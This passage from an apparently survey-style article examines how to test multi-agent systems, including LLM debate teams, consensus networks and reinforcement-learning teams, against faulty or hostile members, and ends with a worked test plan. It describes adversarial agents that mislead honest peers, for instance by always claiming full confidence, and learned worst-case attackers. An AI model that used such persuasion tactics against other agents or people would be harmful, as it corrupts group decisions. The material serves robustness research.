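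Nilayam and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which measures how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all of them had answered correctly at first. When the faulty agent also ran on Llama, the flip rate rose from 14% to 31%, while the share of changes that were harmful fell slightly, from 89% to 87%. Replacing one honest Llama agent with an honest agent running a different model lowered the flip rate to 6%. Part of that improvement may come from the new agent keeping its own correct answers, because the flip rate counts that agent too.

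In *MADBench*, by contrast, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage must have come from the orchestrator, which gave weight to the faulty agents' answers when it made the final decision. A test that scores only the final answer can't show whether the group's members were persuaded or its decision rule failed.

A faulty agent can also persuade others by overstating its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested teams with four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversarial agent that always claimed full confidence. They compared two ways of weighing answers. The first, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), uses the confidence each sender reports. In the second, their own, each agent scores the answers it receives. On 30 commonsense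 questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong models' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% under the first method and from 83% to 82% under the second. The first method might have looked robust if the faulty agent had reported its confidence honestly.

The two weaker models in this test followed the procedure but made more mistakes. Lee and colleagues also class them as faulty, but separately from the adversarial agent, because they can improve during the discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), debate sometimes lowered accuracy even without an adversarial agent, as agents gave up right answers in response to their peers' reasoning. A test of persuasive faults therefore needs a comparison with ordinary debate as well as with agents working alone. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) uses a simpler setup, in which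 a judge reads one correct and one incorrect argument and neither side can reply. This measures persuasion without the influence of a majority.

### Lost and incomplete messages

A message can also go wrong even when the agent that sent it is working properly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, on tasks that included using websites, repairing software and doing office work. They dropped some messages, delayed others, and made others outdated, corrupted or incomplete.

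The researchers call a failure silent if the team carries on without any immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures were silent when a message to the agent that checks or makes the final decision was lost or late, but 26% were silent when the message was corrupted and 76% when it was incomplete. An incomplete message can still look normal, so the receiver may not notice that something is missing. A team that copes well with members that send nothing may therefore still fail when a message loses half its content.

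No single fault was the worst for every task. In one team structure, corrupted messages caused failure in 99.6% of runs on a shopping site but only 3.1% of software repair runs, while incomplete messages caused failure in 53% and 100% of those runs, respectively. The results differ partly because Zhou and colleagues require supporting evidence as well as an answer for some tasks. One run failed even though its final answer was right, because the message had lost three pieces of required evidence.

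Zhou and colleagues found that flat teams succeeded in 53% of runs with faults, while linear and hierarchical teams succeeded in only about 3%. Huang and colleagues found hierarchical teams the most robust, but the two studies use the terms differently. In the flat team of Zhou and colleagues, a second path carries an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. The hierarchical systems of Huang and colleagues give a higher-level agent several versions of the work. In both studies, the most robust teams were those in which the deciding agent could compare the faulty source with another.

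### Groups that have to agree

In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, most failures were missing agreements rather than wrong ones, partly because the fault model has malicious agents prompted to keep the honest agents from agreeing. Malicious agents told to promote a particular number might have caused a different kind of failure. Berdoz and colleagues tested only the first strategy, although they varied the number of malicious agents from one to four.

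The honest agents' prompts also affected the result. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no malicious members reached a valid agreement in 75% of runs, but in only 59% when their prompts warned that malicious agents might be present. If only groups with faulty members receive this warning, part of the measured damage comes from the warning itself.

Stubborn agents also made consensus less common in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026). When up to 10% of a population never changed their opinion, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% with Llama agents and from 91% to 70% with Qwen-7B agents. The average opinion moved only slightly. In the voter model, by contrast, stubborn agents on one side eventually win over every agent they can reach. Language-model agents don't simply copy each other, and the study found that they can adopt opinions outside the range of those they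 have heard.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, the majority's average opinion shifted smoothly, with no tipping point, as the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%. The group may have behaved more like a classical model because a mathematical rule updates each agent's beliefs. Agents with fixed-output faults can therefore persuade some populations of language models and divide others.

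### One wrong agent out of three

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide how language-model agents communicate. In each round, every agent chooses one of six actions, such as working alone, questioning one teammate or sending its answer to everyone. The system learns these choices with QMIX, one of the algorithms to which Mguni and colleagues added MARTA.

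The researchers tested robustness by replacing one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, from 92.86% to 90.00%, compared with 8.57 points for a standard debate method and 10.00 points for two other systems, GPTSwarm and AutoGen.

On a test of only 70 questions, Agent Q-Mix lost two correct answers and the other systems lost six or seven, a difference that could be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their agents learned to limit the influence of an unreliable teammate. But Agent Q-Mix also used 112,000 tokens (small units of text) on these questions, while other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.7 million. Its agents may have resisted the fault because they exchanged less text, just as isolated agents on the consensus grid are safe from every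 neighbour. Comparing how often the agents listened to the faulty member and to the reliable one would help separate the two explanations.

Because the test has only one faulty agent, even a large difference wouldn't show whether the system could withstand two that agree on the same wrong answer, or how much better it would do if their answers differed. The test also doesn't show what would happen if the faulty agent were right most of the time, sent incomplete messages or stopped replying. The faulty agent's role could matter too. Huang and colleagues found that performance was lower when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out, although the differences were only four or five points on 164 coding problems.

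## How should a robustness test vary the kind and number of faulty agents?

Suppose nine agents decide by majority vote. Four are always right, and five are faulty. If the faulty agents are always wrong, they win every vote. If each faulty agent flips a coin instead, the group is wrong only when all five choose wrongly, so it is right about 97% of the time. The number of faulty agents a group can withstand is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the fault model. The table gives the share of votes that end correctly.

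| Faulty agents out of nine | Always wrong | Separate coin flips | One shared coin flip | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 89% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 77% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 64% | 50% | 100% |

A test that stopped at four faulty agents would find no difference between the columns. The two coin-flip columns have the same error rate, but agents that share a coin all vote the same way. The last column depends on the voting rule. Five silent agents are enough to prevent a decision if it needs five matching votes rather than a majority of the votes cast.

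Real reliable agents also make mistakes. In a large group, let $\epsilon$ be the error rate of the reliable agents and $e$ that of the faulty ones, with all errors independent. The vote fails once more than half of all votes are wrong, which happens when the faulty share of the group exceeds

$$\frac{1/2 - \epsilon}{e - \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 44% of the group for agents that are always wrong, 62% for agents that are wrong three-quarters of the time, and 100% for agents that answer by coin flip.

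### Limits for worst-case faults

The best-known limit is the two-thirds rule of Lamport and colleagues, under which a group using unsigned messages needs at least $3k+1$ members to withstand $k$ worst-case ones. A group of nine agents can therefore withstand two but not three, which would require ten. The rule assumes that every message arrives and that the receiver knows who sent it. The limit disappears if members can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them.

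A majority vote among nine agents is still correct when four are always wrong, but nine agents can withstand only two worst-case faults, because tolerating $k$ of them takes at least $3k+1$ agents. In the vote, every reliable agent already knows the right answer, whereas in the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals may start with different information and a traitor can tell each of them something different. A simulation in which each faulty agent sends everyone the same value cannot produce these conflicting messages, so it cannot test the $3k+1$ limit.

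Another limit applies to a central detector that combines one-bit reports from many sensors, a problem that Marano, Matta and Tong studied. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) shows that once hostile sensors exceed a certain share, they can make the reports useless to the detector. For example, suppose each sensor's reading is right with probability 0.9, and hostile sensors report the opposite of their readings. When half of the sensors are hostile, a report from a randomly chosen sensor is right exactly half the time, whatever the truth is. If hostile sensors have access to the truth and always report the opposite, the limit falls from 50% to 44%.

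An attacker that controls more than half of the sensors does the most harm by reversing just enough readings to make the reports uninformative. If it reversed every reading, most reports would be wrong, and a detector that knew this could invert them. Sensors that report at random can never make the reports uninformative while any reliable sensors remain, although the detector has to collect more reports.

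### Limits in a network

In many networks, an agent hears only its neighbours and doesn't know how the rest of the group is connected. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a filter for this situation called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Each agent holds a number, and the reliable agents have to converge on a common one. The designer chooses $F$, the number of faulty agents that the filter should withstand. In every round, each reliable agent

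1. sorts the values it has received from its neighbours;
2. discards the $F$ largest values above its own and the $F$ smallest values below its own, or all the values on that side if there are fewer than $F$;
3. moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

For example, suppose $F$ is 1 and an agent with the value 5 receives 4, 6 and 7 from normal neighbours and 20 from a faulty one. It discards 4 and 20 and moves to 6, the average of 5, 6 and 7. Without the filter it would move to 8.4. If a second faulty neighbour also sends 20, the filter removes only one of the 20s and the agent moves to 9.5. A test should therefore include more faulty agents than the filter is set to handle.

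The filter helps even against the simplest fixed-output fault, an agent that never changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that in ordinary averaging, one such agent can pull all the others to its value. With W-MSR, no reliable agent leaves the range of the reliable agents' starting values as long as no more than $F$ agents are faulty. This is true on any network, but it does not guarantee that the agents agree or that the value they settle on is correct.

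Agreement depends on how the agents are connected. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. At least one group then receives enough outside information to get past the filter. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that $(2F+1)$-robustness guarantees agreement when up to $F$ of each reliable agent's neighbours may be faulty. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that $2F$-robustness is not always enough.

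LeBlanc and colleagues prove an exact condition for a milder case, in which at most $F$ agents in the whole network are faulty and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. The network must be $(F+1,F+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two groups of agents with no members in common, either every member of one group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside that group, or at least $F+1$ agents across the two groups each have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside their own group.

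When nine agents all hear one another, these conditions allow four faulty agents that send everyone the same value, but only two that can send different values to different agents. Three of the second kind are too many because, if three reliable agents hold 0 and three hold 1, the faulty agents can tell each reliable agent the value it already holds. Each reliable agent then hears three opposing values, discards all three and never changes its own.

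The filter can also prevent agreement when no agent is faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent hears the rest of its own group and two members of the other group. If the groups start with different values and $F$ is 2, each agent discards everything it hears from the other group, and the two groups never agree. A square grid like the one used by Fung and colleagues has the same weakness at $F = 1$. If the left half holds 0 and the right half holds 1, each agent on the border has only one neighbour on the other side and discards its value.

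These theorems remain in use, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) restates them. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the W-MSR proof by computer and found several missing steps, as well as imprecise wording in the main theorem. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and Liu, 2021) proved a similar result for learning agents that share their estimates of the team's reward. If each cooperative agent has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, the estimates converge to a bounded common value, but that value is not guaranteed to be correct.

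The network results also show that the total number of faulty agents can be a poor measure of the faults a group faces. On a 16-agent grid, four faulty agents can be placed so that every reliable agent has exactly one faulty neighbour, or so that all four surround a single agent. A test report should therefore give both the total and the largest number of faulty neighbours that any reliable agent has.

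### Teams trained with different shares of hostile agents

No such theorem covers most trained teams, so researchers have to find those teams' limits by experiment. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the share of hostile agents in both training and testing. Their method, ARTS, keeps two policies for every position, one trained to maximise the team's reward and the other to minimise it. In each training episode, ARTS assigns a fixed share of the positions, chosen at random, to their hostile policies. A team of $N$ agents therefore needs only $2N$ policies, instead of a separate hostile team for every possible arrangement. The cooperative agents can't tell which teammates are hostile.

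In a simulated factory with 25 machines, four or eight agents had to visit the right machines and reach the exit within 50 steps, without obstructing each other on the conveyor belts. The share of hostile agents was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and the researchers trained 50 teams for each setting. They then drew 50 pairs of cooperative and hostile teams, mostly from different training runs, and tested each pair in 100 episodes. The score was the share of cooperative agents that finished their tasks.

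Some of these tests used a share of hostile agents that the team had not met in training. Teams trained with QMIX and no hostile members still completed more than half of their tasks when up to half of the agents were hostile, but never did so when the share was 75% or higher. Teams trained at 75% coped well at that level, but in the eight-agent factory they completed fewer tasks alongside agents that had trained only with cooperative partners. Phan and colleagues suggest that the agents trained at 75% had become too cautious, because hostile agents block paths and an agent that can't recognise them learns to avoid everyone.

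The experiment also compared random and hostile behaviour. Replacing teammates with random agents exposed the fewest failures, with a failure rate above 50% only in the eight-agent factory. Most of the learned hostile agents caused failure rates above 60%, with a maximum of 71%. But random agents replaced half of the team in these tests, while learned ones replaced three-quarters or more, which may explain part of the difference. The tests that varied the share of hostile agents have a similar problem. Each used agents trained at that same share, so their skill could have changed along with their number.

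Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, avoided having to choose a single share of hostile agents for training. Their method, RADAR, draws a new share at random for every ten episodes and alternates between updating the cooperative and hostile policies. It is based on VDN, which works for teams of any size because it simply sums the agents' individual values.

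Before training, the researchers prepared test agents from separate training runs, with ten sets of cooperative partners and ten sets of hostile agents for each share (25%, 50% and 75%). They used the same test agents for every method. The tests covered two versions of the factory, with 4 and 16 agents, and two of a hunting game, with 4 and 8 agents. They trained 20 teams per method for 40,000 episodes each.

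RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four environments, and several ordinary methods matched it in the smallest hunting game. With unfamiliar cooperative partners, it scored slightly below the best ordinary methods in three environments and above them in the 16-agent factory. No fixed share of hostile agents did as well in every environment. Training without hostile agents worked better than training with half of them hostile in the small factory, but worse in the large one. When a single cooperative agent trained against an otherwise hostile team, performance improved quickly at first, then fell as the hostile agents learned to block it.

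These results support varying the number of hostile agents in training, with two reservations. The test agents came from versions of RADAR, so their behaviour may have been more familiar to RADAR teams than to other teams. The published rule also rounds the number of hostile agents up, so if the code follows it, a four-agent team trains with one, two, three or four hostile agents equally often and almost never with none. In that case, adding fault-free episodes might reduce the small loss in cooperation.

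Later studies have extended other parts of the test. Li and colleagues covered many more kinds of disturbance, but they tested only with one faulty agent or with all agents faulty. MARTA varied the timing of the faults.

### Realistic or worst-case faults?

Researchers disagree about whether a test should imitate the faults engineers expect or look for the most damaging ones. A realistic test can estimate how often a system will fail in use. Most broken sensors don't coordinate or time their failures, and a method designed for agents that do may perform worse in ordinary conditions, as the over-cautious ARTS teams did. W-MSR also requires more connections than many networks have, and *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that robots with few neighbours may discard every message.

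*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) compared W-MSR with a less demanding rule, under which each agent keeps giving some weight to its own starting value. This rule did better in a sparse network where each agent had three neighbours and two agents were malicious. However, the comparison used the best weight, which a designer who doesn't know the attack would have to guess.

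Supporters of worst-case tests can reply that random faults make a method look more robust than it is, because agents that flip coins are often right and rarely all make the same mistake at once. A realistic fault can also be almost as harmful as the worst one. In plain averaging, one stuck sensor is enough to control the whole group. Preparing for hostile agents doesn't have to reduce cooperation much, since RADAR lost only a little in three environments and gained some in the fourth.

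A simulated attacker, however, is only as harmful as its designer or its training makes it. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues show how much an attack depends on its target. Their agents learn separate but similar tasks and share their network parameters with their neighbours. To mislead a chosen neighbour, an attacker with full knowledge of the system alters what one agent sends.

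Suppose the target combines five numbers. Four are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker controls the fifth. If the target takes the average, the attacker can move the result to 10 by sending 40. If it takes the median, the result stays between 2 and 3 whatever the attacker sends. An attack designed for averaging would therefore make a median-based method look safer than it is, because the best attack on a median has to stay close to the honest values.

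A group can also withstand a hostile agent but fail against a simpler fault. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues described earlier, agents trained against hostile teammates coped worse with a crashed teammate than agents trained for crashes did.

The value of worst-case protection depends largely on how often hostile behaviour will occur and how much harm a failure would do. In an invented example, an ordinary team completes 95% of its missions normally and 40% with hostile members present, while a cautious team completes 88% and 65%. The cautious team does better on average only if hostile members are present in more than about 22% of missions. If a single failed mission could kill people, the cautious team may be the better choice at a much lower rate. A tester rarely knows the rate of hostile behaviour or the harm from a failure, so it is best to measure performance under both kinds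 of fault and report the results separately, because a single average would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

### A worked test plan

In one test of a method for learning whom to trust, sixteen agents on a square grid have to find the right answer, 0 or 1, which the program redraws for each 30-round episode. Each reliable agent starts with the right answer 90% of the time. In each round, it draws three values at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts, and adopts the majority. If agents copied a single value instead, one persistent fault would eventually decide the outcome, so there would be no threshold number of faults for the test to find.

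**Error rate and persistence.** One rule can vary these two separately. In the first round, a faulty agent is wrong with probability $e$. In every later round, it repeats its previous status, right or wrong, with probability $\rho$. Otherwise it draws a new status, which is again wrong with probability $e$. Its long-run error rate is $e$ for any $\rho$, but its errors come in streaks with an average length of

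$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)(1-e)}.$$

The table gives the average streak in rounds, ignoring the end of the episode.

| Error rate | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 6.7 | Whole episode |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | Whole episode |
| 75% | 4 | 20 | Whole episode |
| 100% | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |

At a 50% error rate, an agent with $\rho = 0$ is the coin-flipper, and an agent with $\rho = 1$ has the same pattern of errors as one that always sends 0. Comparing cells in the same row shows the effect of persistence, and comparing cells in the same column shows the effect of the error rate. Persistence makes no difference at 100%, so the bottom row counts as one fault, and the table contains ten kinds of faulty agent.

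**Other kinds of fault.** A silent agent, a contrarian and a worst-case agent bring the total to 13. The contrarian responds to its neighbours' values from the previous round. The worst-case agent learns to lower the group's success rate, and may send different values to different neighbours. It has to train against the method under test, as the attack on the median illustrates.

**Number.** The test should include numbers of faulty agents below and above each expected breaking point. For the majority-of-three rule, the limits calculated earlier are 11% for always-wrong agents and 33% for coin-flippers, or about 1.8 and 5.3 agents out of 16. The same calculation gives 16%, or about 2.5 agents, for agents that are wrong three-quarters of the time. These figures are only a guide, because a grid will behave somewhat differently from a large group in which everyone hears everyone. Testing 0,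 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 faulty agents covers both sides of all three limits.

**Position, onset and coordination.** The faulty agents occupy either random positions or adjacent ones. They fail either from the start or after round 10, and they either draw their errors separately or share one draw. Coordination doesn't apply to a single faulty agent, and when there are only two possible values, agents that are always wrong necessarily agree.

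Under the plan, researchers train teams in five ways: with no faults, with always-wrong agents, with coin-flippers, with agents at 50% and $\rho = 1$, and with a mixture of these three faults. For all but the fault-free teams, the program redraws the number of faulty agents (from zero to eight) and their positions every episode, so that a team can't succeed by memorising where the faults are. The researchers then evaluate every team on all 13 faults, including those it didn't train with.

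To see how well training carries over to a different fault, a robustness test should compare teams on the same evaluation fault. Suppose teams trained on coin flips have a success rate of 0.85 against coin-flippers and 0.70 against always-wrong agents, while teams trained on always-wrong agents score 0.80 against those same agents. Training on coin flips instead of always-wrong agents then lowers the success rate by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.70. The drop from 0.85 to 0.70 is larger because it also includes the extra damage that always-wrong agents do.

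The contrarian is the held-out fault. The researchers leave it out of all training and don't look at its results until they have finished designing the method. If they change the method after seeing those results, they need a new held-out fault.

The three baselines (trust-all, isolation and the oracle) face the same faults in the same positions. If faults start after round 10, the oracle should ignore an agent only from the moment it fails, because its earlier messages are still useful. None of the baselines needs training, but the worst-case agents have to train separately against trust-all. They have nothing to learn against isolation or the oracle, since neither uses faulty messages.

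### Counting the runs and cutting them

Combining 13 kinds of fault with five counts and two settings each for position, onset and coordination gives 520 conditions, or 521 with the fault-free one. Thirty training runs in each condition would produce 15,630 teams. Testing every team in every condition would take more than eight million evaluations.

Most of the saving comes from separating training from evaluation. A trained team can be tested with any number of faults, so the plan needs only 30 teams for each of the five kinds of training. The main evaluation combines every kind of fault with every number of faulty agents, using random positions, faults from the start and separate draws. Including the fault-free condition, this makes 66 conditions.

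Covering position, onset and coordination then takes only 17 more tests. The researchers run all eight combinations of these factors with six agents at a 50% error rate, which is close to the expected breaking point. They do this once with $\rho = 0$ and once with $\rho = 1$. One combination in each set is already in the main evaluation, which leaves 14. For always-wrong agents, they use two faulty agents and vary only position and onset, which adds three.

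| | Every combination | Reduced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 521 | 83 |
| Trained teams | 15,630 | 150 |
| Evaluations | About 8.1 million | 12,450 |

Attackers add training runs in both columns. Training one for every team would double the number of runs, so the reduced plan trains them for ten teams of each kind and for ten trust-all groups, 60 in total. The other teams' results may look slightly too good because they face attackers trained against similar teams, so the researchers should report those results separately.

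If each training run takes 20,000 episodes, as in the study by Fung and colleagues, training the 150 teams and 60 attackers takes 4.2 million episodes. The evaluations, at 200 episodes each, add another 2.5 million. Training a separate team for every combination of conditions and runs would take more than 300 million episodes before any evaluation.

The reduced plan still allows comparisons of error rates, levels of persistence, numbers of faulty agents and kinds of training. It cannot show whether position matters more for a contrarian than for a coin-flipper, or whether teams do better after training with one particular number of faulty agents. A researcher who expects either effect should add the conditions needed to test it and drop others, such as the 25% error rate if it hardly affects the group in a short pilot.

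The three side factors also allow a further cut. Four of their eight combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of each factor:

| Position | Onset | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Start | Separate |
| Random | Late | Shared |
| Adjacent | Start | Shared |
| Adjacent | Late | Separate |

Each setting appears in two of the four conditions, and any two settings of different factors appear together in one. However, an effect of two factors together looks like an effect of the third. For example, if adjacent faulty agents do extra damage only when they share their errors, these conditions would make early faults look worse than late ones. Removing eight conditions saves 1,200 of the 12,450 evaluations, so it is worthwhile only where each evaluation is slow or expensive, as with physical robots.
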